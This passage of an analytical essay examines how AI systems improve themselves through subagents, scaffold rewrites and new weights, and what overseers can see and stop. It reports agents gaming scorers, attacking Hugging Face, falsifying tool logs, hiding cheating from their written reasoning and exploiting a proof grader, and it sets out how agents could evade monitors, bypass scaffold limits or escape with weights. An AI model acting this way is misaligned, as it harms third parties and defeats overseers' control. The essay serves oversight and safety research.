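Training also lowers the cost of using a skill. Suppose an orchestrator solves a kind of task by running fifty subagents at $1 each, and the company can spend $100,000 to train a model that solves it in one $1 run. Training pays for itself after

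$$\frac{100{,}000}{50 - 1} \approx 2{,}041$$

tasks. A lab with millions of customers could reach that number within hours. For a problem that only needs solving once, such as Navier–Stokes, paying for the subagents makes more sense. AI research includes both kinds of task. Debugging a failed experiment comes up constantly, while the choice of a new architecture may come up once a year.

Competition favors new models too, because companies use them to attract customers. But companies also sell coding agents and compete on their scaffolds. The pressure to release new models could also weaken. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies establish shared safety standards. If a slowdown restricted training but let companies keep running existing models, scaffolds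 and subagents would account for more of the progress.

The first two arguments for weights seem stronger than the arguments against them. A good scaffold search might well win the two-by-two test over a few weeks, but new weights probably would over a year or more.

### What the published forecasts predict

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published dates for automated AI research, and OpenAI and the AI Futures Project have too. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its most recent dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives later dates in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

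| Source | What it predicts | When | Pathway it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its successor without people | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | Successor training |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | A goal of March 2028, without odds | Teams of agents that help build better models |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | Mainly successor training |
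| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Mainly successor training |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 | Better algorithms on a fixed pool of chips |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 | None in particular |

Clark puts the odds at "60%+" in one part of the essay and about 60% in another. The prediction is about what a model can do, so it could come true even if no company lets a model do it. Clark expects a demonstration within a year or two, but with a weaker model, because frontier models cost far more and depend on the hard work of many people. The 2027 figure is lower because Clark thinks AI research needs some creativity that models haven't yet shown in a major way.

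In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Clark describes the predicted system as one that a person could tell to "make a better version of yourself". That wording is looser than the essay's, because an agent could satisfy it by rewriting its scaffold. The essay is clear that the model trains a successor, and it treats managing subagents as one of the skills that would help.

OpenAI's date is a target rather than a forecast. Kahn describes the planned system as one that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) describes it as a multi-agent research system, and Pachocki imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI is therefore counting on many agents to do the research. It wants that research to advance deep learning, so much of the benefit should end up in new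 weights.

The AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, is a sharp revision. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had barely changed. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave only a 50% chance at the time that AI researchers would reach the "likely in 2027" milestone before 2029.

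METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did the most to change Lifland and colleagues' minds. It estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They convert these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In August, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

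Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, puts the first milestone in July or September 2027. Extending the growth in how much staff say AI helps them puts it in mid-2028. The full model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7-fold estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The general conclusion therefore doesn't depend on one extrapolation, but several of the methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data.

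Outsiders can't check that estimate properly. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Google found no significant acceleration of its own research this autumn, so Anthropic may be unusual. But METR saw evidence that other outsiders didn't, so the estimate is a serious reason to expect faster successor training than forecasters expected in the summer.

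Erdil's disagreement with Kokotajlo is mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better algorithms that make a fixed pool of chips more productive, and progress speeds up enormously before it tapers off. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's dates have moved earlier too. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades, although that may not mean exactly the same as full automation.

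None of these forecasts gives odds on whether scaffolds or weights will contribute more. Genewein and colleagues come closest to addressing the question. Their categories of recursive self-improvement include changes to an AI system's design, better data and knowledge, and cooperation among specialized agents. They see arguments on both sides about whether cooperation will play a major role, and note that today's groups of agents gain mostly from working in parallel, since their specialization is often superficial. But their categories don't match the two pathways, because better data, for example, can improve a frozen model through its prompts or a new model through training. Liu and colleagues also classify self-improvement, by what improves and who drives it, but don't forecast which kind will dominate.

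The published dates therefore support only an indirect conclusion about which pathway will dominate. The most specific dates are based on the assumptions that AI systems will keep producing better models and that teams of agents will do much of the work.

### Compute for experiments

Agents need chips to run experiments, however fast they propose them. This limits the weights pathway most, because experiments on successor models are often large. Scaffold searches need far fewer chips, mainly to run the model, but a company with thousands of subagents has to take chips from training or buy more.

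Genewein and colleagues provide figures that show how much chips matter. They estimate that hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Multiplying these gives the growth in "effective compute", the amount of hardware that would do the same work without the better algorithms:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 \approx 11.$$

If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, each year would bring two years' worth, or a ninefold gain, and effective compute would grow about 34-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to measure this kind of growth, that is only about 45% faster than without the doubling. The rest of the growth depends on how quickly chips can be made and construction completed.

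Better judgment could ease the compute limit by getting more from each experiment. If one experiment in ten helps, an agent that raises that to one in five by choosing better doubles the yield with the same chips. This is why the AI Futures Project gives research taste so much weight, and why the mixed evidence on Claude's choice of next steps matters. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree largely about how far this can go. Neither expects scaffolds to replace training if chips run short, but a severe shortage would make scaffold edits much more attractive because they need little compute.

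### Human review

People still check much of what agents produce, so Amdahl's law applies here too. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes instant, the whole becomes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. In a LessWrong discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one commenter considers a case where half of researchers' time originally went to work other than coding, and extra code can't substitute for that work. In that case, even instant coding can at most double the amount of useful code they produce. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as before, so either their other work has also sped up or they now write more code for each useful result.

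ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. If that work had taken 26% of researchers' time and became instant, with everything else unchanged, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR's estimate implies a larger speedup, which is possible because Claude also helps with tasks it doesn't lead.

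Human review slows short improvement cycles proportionally more than long ones. Suppose an automated round of scaffold rewriting takes two hours and a person then needs four hours to approve the edit. Making the automated part instant would cut the cycle from six hours to four, only a 1.5-fold speed-up. If a successor model takes six weeks to train and one week to review, making the training instant would speed up the cycle sevenfold. Scaffold rewriting keeps its short cycles only if a program approves most edits or people review them in batches.

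However, feedback can become strong without people leaving the loop entirely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes that much of the possible gain can remain if people evaluate and adopt AI contributions efficiently. Pachocki expects trust to become the harder limit, with progress increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

### Weak verifiers

An improvement loop needs a score that stays meaningful as the system improves. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and warn that self-improvement may stall or degenerate if feedback can't keep up.

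*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's objection that defining a metric an AI system can't game is most of the work of building general AI. Patel replies that pre-training already has an excellent metric in how well a model predicts unseen text. Other metrics could include how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Progress on one good metric can carry over to other tasks, as it did with the Transformer, which was designed for translation but turned out to be useful for much else.

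If Patel is right, this favors changes to weights. A program can measure how well a new model predicts text quickly and precisely. A new scaffold doesn't change that score, so scaffold searches have to rely on complete tasks, which cost more to run and give noisier results. But a model that predicts text well may still make a poor agent, so companies training agents eventually have to test them on complete tasks too.

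Patel also cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better ways to filter it and generate synthetic examples. Machine learning researchers can do this work without being experts in other fields, and agents might be able to do it too. The study used public datasets, so it may miss what the leading companies do with private ones.

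Weak verifiers slow both pathways, but they would most affect which pathway dominates if they worked well for some tasks and poorly for others. For example, if companies had reliable tests for coding tasks but poor measures of general ability, that would favor scaffolds for coding agents, even while companies struggled to train better general models.

### Labs, outsiders and users of open weights

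A frontier lab can change every part of the system, so it can put an idea into the scaffold, have thousands of subagents test it, and train the next model on what works. Over a year or more, new weights will probably account for most of the labs' lasting gains, and subagents will do a growing share of the research behind those gains.

If an outside company can only call a model through the internet, and the provider doesn't offer fine-tuning, the company's agents can improve only by running more subagents or rewriting the scaffold. In the two-by-two example, the company's own work raises the score from 40 to 55. The provider then releases a better model, and the score rises to 80 without any training by the company. Scaffolds would dominate the company's self-improvement, but most of its total gain could still come from the provider's new weights.

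People who download open weights can use both pathways, though they have fewer chips and usually start from weaker models. PostTrainBench, which Clark describes, tests whether agents can fine-tune small open models to do well on benchmarks. By April 2026, the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions that human experts at AI companies had trained. But those agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and the models they trained had at most about 4 billion weights. A frontier model was improving a much weaker one, as in the "Teacher" setup in *RSI-Env*.

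The first complete loop may still appear among small models, because a failed attempt costs thousands of dollars rather than millions. Consistent with this, Clark expects an early demonstration below the frontier. Such a demonstration would show that an AI system can train its own replacement, but the replacement could remain far behind the labs' existing models.

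## What overseers can see in each pathway

A lab that uses both pathways may have thousands of subagents working on the model that will replace them. The people overseeing that work need to notice when something goes wrong, and the evidence they have depends on which part of the system is changing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

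| Change | What people can read | What they can't read directly |
|---|---|---|
| Running more subagents | Briefs, messages, tool calls, written reasoning and results | Anything the agents work out without writing it down |
| Rewriting the scaffold | Every edited line, the version history and the test scores | Nothing is hidden, but an edit may be hard to understand |
| Updating weights in place | The training data, the rewards, and test results before and after | What the changed numbers do |
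| Training a successor | The training code and data, and transcripts of the agents that prepared them | What the new model learned |

Scaffold edits are the easiest to inspect. A program can list exactly which lines changed, and a reviewer can read them before the new version runs. People caught the Darwin Gödel Machine's best-known trick this way. But code can be fully visible and still hard to interpret, as Weco's evolved agent shows.

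*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) gives an idea of how much readable code helps. The researchers let AI agents game the evaluation on tasks where the pass mark was higher than the best honest result they had achieved themselves. They confirmed 505 hacks in 677 attempts. A panel of language models that saw only the submitted code and the reported scores missed 33 of the 505, or 6.5%. If a scaffold search produced ten such hacks, and the panel had an independent 6.5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be

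$$1 - 0.935^{10} \approx 0.49.$$

The real miss rate may be higher, because the count includes only confirmed hacks. Even without permission to cheat, the 17 models in the study gamed open-ended research tasks 30.5% of the time, compared with 2.9% for tasks that asked for one specific piece of fast code. So models seem to cheat most in the kind of work needed to build a successor.

### The argument that subagents are easier to monitor

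Subagents receive instructions and report back in text, and most current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A company that delegates work to subagents can therefore keep a searchable record of nearly all of it. Training a model produces billions of numbers instead of a readable record.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts, describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal that monitors have. It adds that oversight is easier because today's systems store memories and communicate in text. If future systems stored memories as lists of numbers, or kept updating their weights between sessions, much of that advantage would disappear.

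Frozen weights also help because what reviewers learn about a model in March still applies in June, at least if the scaffold hasn't changed much.

These are good reasons to expect that investigators can work out what a group of agents did, but weaker reasons to expect that anyone will notice in time, as OpenAI found out in July 2026.

### 1,200 agents on a message board

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of these supposedly isolated agents used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

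Investigators reconstructed much of what happened. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a general way to fool the scoring program. That search led to the attack, mainly because the agents expected Hugging Face to hold clues about how the scoring worked. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical.

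All of this came weeks later. OpenAI's technical report describes what its staff saw at the time:

| Date | What people noticed |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run and its message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
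| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had tampered with an internal system, and took it offline |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| July 19 | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, at first without any known link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier |

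Staff had seen agents using a message board more than six weeks before the attack. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand why the messages mattered.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor wasn't running on these agents. OpenAI is judging its own tool with hindsight, but the claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. If the claim is right, the main failure was that the agents' chains of thought weren't being monitored.

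### Why the text was hard to use

A group of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ possible pairs, so for 1,200 agents the number is

$$\frac{1{,}200 \times 1{,}199}{2} = 719{,}400.$$

Doubling the number of agents would roughly quadruple the number of pairs. The pair count overstates how much there is to read, because the agents shared one board and sent a little over 70,000 messages and files, or about one for every ten pairs. It matters more for working out who influenced whom. This was easier for the investigators because influence was concentrated. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

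The transcripts are harder for overseers to review than the messages. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged 2 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, so they gave most of the reading to AI analysts, at a cost of roughly $400,000. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst didn't clearly say that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other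 agents on the board had approved the change.

The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that AI monitors, often built from a developer's own models, are now the main oversight of agents that companies run internally. A shared bias in those models could therefore affect both the agents and their monitors.

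The agents also developed a shorthand, often writing messages as long strings of capital letters and abbreviations joined by underscores. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have, because they expected the scorer to disqualify it. Wijk and colleagues worked out the vocabulary, but found messages and snippets of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of context. The shorthand probably developed for convenience, since the agents were rarely trying to deceive people. A group trying to deceive people could presumably make its messages much harder to read.

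A harmful project can also consist of steps that each look harmless. Suppose one group of agents in a thousand is planning something harmful, and a certain step, such as looking up how a test is scored, is twice as likely in such a group as in an innocent one. After seeing that step once, a monitor should raise its estimate from about 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, which is too low to justify alerting anyone. Ten independent clues of the same strength would multiply the odds by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ and make harm about as likely as not. But if those clues are spread across several transcripts, a monitor that checks each transcript separately would not combine them.

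On the message board, some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Judged only by its result, such a run looks like an ordinary failure. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* worries that staff will increasingly see only AI-written summaries of many transcripts, where this kind of coordination would be easy to miss.

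The agents also falsified the recorded output of tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot, but they can't rule out subtler ones. The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, even though anyone reading the full transcript would see it. The reasoning was therefore more trustworthy here than the log of actions.

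### A conference where nobody read the complaints

A simulated mathematics conference at Google DeepMind went wrong much faster. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how researchers asked 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 unproven statements in Lean. The agents could post on a public board, message each other directly, and read a shared library that held every accepted proof. Each problem closed permanently once any agent solved it.

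The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had honestly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading program that let it redefine the symbols in a statement, making the statement trivially true without changing the text that the grader checked. The library published the fake proofs along with the real ones, and other agents copied the method. By 12:43 the agents had faked solutions to the other 34 problems.

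Nine agents used the trick without hesitation, five used it after first refusing, 24 objected, and the remaining 62 never noticed. Nobody had told the agents who objected to police the others. One of them audited the library, worked out what had happened and warned three colleagues. Another tested the flaw, declined to use it, reported it and left the simulation.

Some of the objectors complained through a channel they understood to reach the organizers. The researchers read the complaints only after the run had ended. Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2026), also reports that nobody was actively monitoring the channel.

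The researchers argue that cutting off communication between the agents would not have prevented the cheating and would have kept them from auditing one another. Cutting it off would surely have slowed the spread, since the later cheaters learned the trick from the shared library. But the researchers are right that the library made the fraud visible. The cheating recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke.

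In both cases the evidence was in text that people read too late. Subagents are easier to investigate than changed weights, but they are easier to supervise only if something reads their text as they write it, connects what different agents are doing, and alerts a person who can act. At the conference, that person would have had less than half an hour to act.

### Whether written reasoning stays reliable

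The argument for monitoring subagents depends heavily on their reasoning being informative, which depends on how developers trained the model. A change to the weights can therefore make every later subagent run harder to monitor, even if the scaffold and messages look the same. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called written reasoning a promising but possibly fragile way to oversee AI, and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

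Penalizing a model for writing about cheating can unintentionally train it to hide the cheating. Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes the tests and loses half a point if it writes about cheating. Cheating openly earns 0.5 and cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so training would favor silent cheating. One reply in the LessWrong discussion is that a separate phase of training could reward only readable reasoning, so that the two goals never compete. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) pursues a similar idea.

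Training can also affect written reasoning by making it shorter. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested three ways of shortening it on models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The paper distinguishes faithfulness (roughly, whether the written steps match how the model reached its answer) from monitorability (whether a reader can still detect what matters). The shortened reasoning was mostly less faithful but still mostly monitorable, and the models' output disclosed the influence of a misleading cue about as often as before. This is reassuring, though much larger models may behave differently.

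The evidence from the largest models is less comforting. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI says this was unintentional, but Pachocki expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor.

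Even when a model writes out its reasoning, it may leave out the important part. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), coding agents submitted programs that gamed their tests, while their reasoning either didn't mention the trick or presented it as legitimate. The same model could recognize such a trick as cheating but made excuses for it when judging its own work. Here a monitor that read the code would have done better than one that read only the reasoning.

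Written reasoning is still worth reading, as the July transcripts show, but it has been getting less informative since then. So a company can't assume that a monitor that works on today's model will work as well on the next one.

### Testing new weights

Since nobody can read a weight change directly, companies compare the model's behavior before and after it. They give both versions the same prompts, under the same scaffold, and look for differences in ability, honesty, refusals and whatever else they chose to measure.

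Testing works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. By the formula for repeated tries at one problem, a company needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears once in 1,000 cases, and about 300,000 for one that appears once in 100,000. Cursor's five-hour release cycle leaves little time for that many tests. A company can also watch how the model behaves after release, which is how Cursor noticed that Composer was avoiding edits. Running more tests won't reveal a fault that appears only after a trigger the tests don't contain.

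Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Taylor and colleagues warn that this already threatens the validity of some audits. Testing after every update is less useful if the model has learned to recognize tests.

The company also has to know what to test for, and training can change traits that nobody meant to change. In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics, but the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a later experiment in which models learned to game harmless tasks and then misbehaved in other ways. This probably happens because a gradient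 step strengthens whatever makes the training examples more probable, and a general tendency to cut corners or deceive people can do that as well as a narrow habit can.

Reading the training data doesn't fully solve this. In another 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model to favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a copy of the original model on those numbers, the copy came to favor owls too, though no list mentioned them. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models didn't start from the same original model. A model trained on its own output always shares its origin with the model that wrote the data, so hidden transfer is a particular concern for in-place updates. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still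 make a model misaligned.

Before-and-after tests therefore work best for changes that a company expects. Developers know to test for emergent misalignment because researchers have already found it, but they probably won't test for a trait that nobody has seen yet.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A monitor can look at a model's activations without waiting for the model to write or do something. Activations are the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it works, and they change with every token.

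The simplest tool is a probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and triggers an alert if the total is high enough. Researchers train it on labeled examples, such as transcripts with and without deception, so it can detect only the kind of thing those examples show. A probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per token, compared with billions for the model, so a company can run one all the time. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by AI reviewers, AI investigators and finally people.

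Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a more open-ended tool that translates activations into sentences. One copy of the model, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a written description. A second copy, $R$, sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the error

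$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2,$$

so the description has to contain enough information to rebuild $h$.

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used this tool and found cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, even though it hadn't said so. Before-and-after tests need this kind of check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI auditors investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Those auditors did better than ones with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

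However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could help $R$ reconstruct the activation and still mislead a person, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

Lindsey's December 2026 update is a fair guide to the state of this work. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, to building safety tools that could help within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Tools that translate activations into text now work well enough that Anthropic bases some of its monitors for real traffic on them, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

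*Rogue AI agents*, a LessWrong post on monitoring, argues that being able to interpret something inside a model doesn't prove that this improves safety more than simpler methods do. A probe that flags the same transcripts as a simpler text monitor adds little. Interpretability tools are most valuable when the text looks innocent, but that is also when their accuracy is hardest to check.

They also need access to the model. Henry points out that, as far as the reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal activity during or after the July attack. By the time METR and Redwood arrived, OpenAI had restricted the model so that even its own researchers could not query it. Companies routinely keep transcripts, but activations are usually lost unless someone saves them. Investigators can recompute them by running the transcript through the same weights, but not if the company has deleted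 or replaced the model without keeping a copy.

Comparing the insides of an old model and a new one is easier when the new one is a fine-tuned version of the old. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron (a small unit inside the network) in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behavior that researchers had hidden in open-weight models, including cases of emergent misalignment and the owl-style transfer. The method relies on each neuron having a counterpart, which fine-tuning preserves but a new architecture does not. A company also has to train a new translator for a successor's activations, since the tool by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues starts from copies of the model it reads. Overseers' tools may therefore be least tested when a new successor takes over.

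## What it takes to stop or contain each pathway

Noticing a problem is useful only if somebody can stop it. Each kind of change to an AI system depends on something a person or company can withhold, from a training cluster to permission to edit one file.

| Change | What it needs | Who can withhold it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running more subagents | Inference compute and permission to start agents | The company running the agents, the model's provider, the cloud company | Stop the runs |
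| Rewriting the scaffold | Write access to code, prompts and notes | Whoever controls those files | Restore an earlier version |
| Updating weights in place | Write access to the weights, and hardware for training | Whoever holds the weights | Reload a saved copy of the old weights |
| Training a successor | A training cluster, usually for weeks | The lab, its cloud provider, chip suppliers, governments | Go back to the old model |

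### The points of control

Subagents are the easiest to cut off, because each one has to keep requesting output from a model on somebody's servers. If the provider refuses the requests, the subagent stops. A company can also limit how many subagents an orchestrator may start, but the server has to enforce that limit, because an agent that can edit its scaffold can raise any limit set there.

A company can require a person to approve every edit to the official scaffold. But an agent that can write and run programs can build a second scaffold in its working folder, with new prompts and a new way of dividing tasks, and use it to call the same model. To fully control scaffold rewriting, the company also has to control which programs may call the model.

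Running training on separate machines usually protects weights better, but AI research agents need access to those machines to do their jobs. Training a frontier successor also takes thousands of chips, which gives cloud providers, chip suppliers and governments some control over it, though they have no control over a one-line edit to a prompt.

### What nobody can take back

Restoring an old version of a system doesn't undo what the newer version did. Stopping a subagent doesn't recall an email it sent or delete data it copied. A company can reload old weights only if it kept them. Even then, any other model it trained on the faulty model's output may have picked up the fault, as the owl experiment showed.

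Once a copy of a model's weights leaves the company, whoever holds it can fine-tune it, put it in any scaffold and run as many subagents as their chips allow. Companies that release open weights accept this from the start. Other companies can slow a transfer by limiting outgoing traffic. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, sending the 54 gigabytes of Qwen3.6-27B takes about seven minutes, and a model with a trillion weights would take about four and a half hours. At 10 megabits per second, the larger model would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025.

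An agent that escapes without its weights is easier to stop, because it still has to call a model to choose its next step, and the model's developer can refuse those calls. The agent might get around this by using stolen credentials for another company's model or by downloading an open-weight one. Its scaffold and notes are small files that can work with other models, as LIFE-HARNESS showed, so changing models wouldn't necessarily make it much less capable.

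### OpenAI's shutdown and pauses

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are isolated software environments where a model can run code, and many kinds of reinforcement learning depend on them. OpenAI later restored the service with significant extra restrictions.

The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold and temporarily halted inference jobs that could run code or reach outside networks so that staff could review them one by one. These restrictions affected both pathways by limiting what agents could do and how models were trained.

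A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited internet access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company as saying this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI has also made it easier to stop individual jobs. According to CPO Magazine, a process that triggers an alert must be shut down unless a human investigator dismisses the alert as a false positive within a limited time. Shutting down by default is sensible, because in June on-call staff looked at a suspicious run and let it continue. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

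OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The Navier–Stokes agents averaged about 410,000 tokens per second, so a run of that size could produce another 14 million tokens before it stopped. That is about 1,400 per agent, enough for each to make several more tool calls. Stopping model output also doesn't necessarily stop programs the agents have already started on other machines.

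Still, a faster halt would have made little difference in the July incident, because OpenAI's staff took weeks to act on the warning signs.

### Computing power moves to whatever is still allowed

On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while computing power for other model classes rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

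These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%. If the Astra class started with 100 units, it lost 59.2, and the other classes gained 85% of that, or about 50.3. Since that gain was a 17.2% increase, the other classes must have started with about 292 units. The total therefore fell from about 392 units to about 383.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that the compute "moved rather than stopped". OpenAI draws a similar conclusion and adds that discussions about the pace of AI should include what happens to chips that new controls free up.

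Restricting one pathway could also free chips for the other. If a rule stopped companies from training successors but did not limit inference, a company could use its idle training chips to run subagents. Those subagents could rewrite scaffolds, build training data and test ideas on small models, so the company would be ready to train a much better successor when the rule ended. A rule that limited only subagents would similarly free chips for training.

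However, moving the chips doesn't preserve all the progress. OpenAI measured how many chips each model class received but didn't measure what researchers learned from using them. If an hour of work on the other models was worth half as much as an hour on Astra, the shift made up for only about 42% of the lost value. The data cover just one week, and OpenAI says only that they are consistent with substitution.

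A proposal on Willison's blog would restrict agents more narrowly. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. The stated reason is that the frontier then wouldn't advance, by definition. That seems wrong, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one, and the leading lab could keep working with its second-best model. The restriction might still slow the leader and spread power more evenly.

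### What triggers a new safety assessment

Companies consider restrictions before an incident happens. Their safety frameworks specify when to retest a model, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that these rules focus too much on training and too little on scaffolds. Companies revise the frameworks often, so the table gives dates.

| Rules | Triggers based on training | What covers scaffolds and inference |
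|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024–25 versions) | A fourfold rise in effective compute since the last full assessment | A new assessment after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other ways to draw out a model's abilities |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new or updated deployment that might reach a capability threshold | Agentic systems that substantially advance the frontier, and major changes in how a model is deployed |
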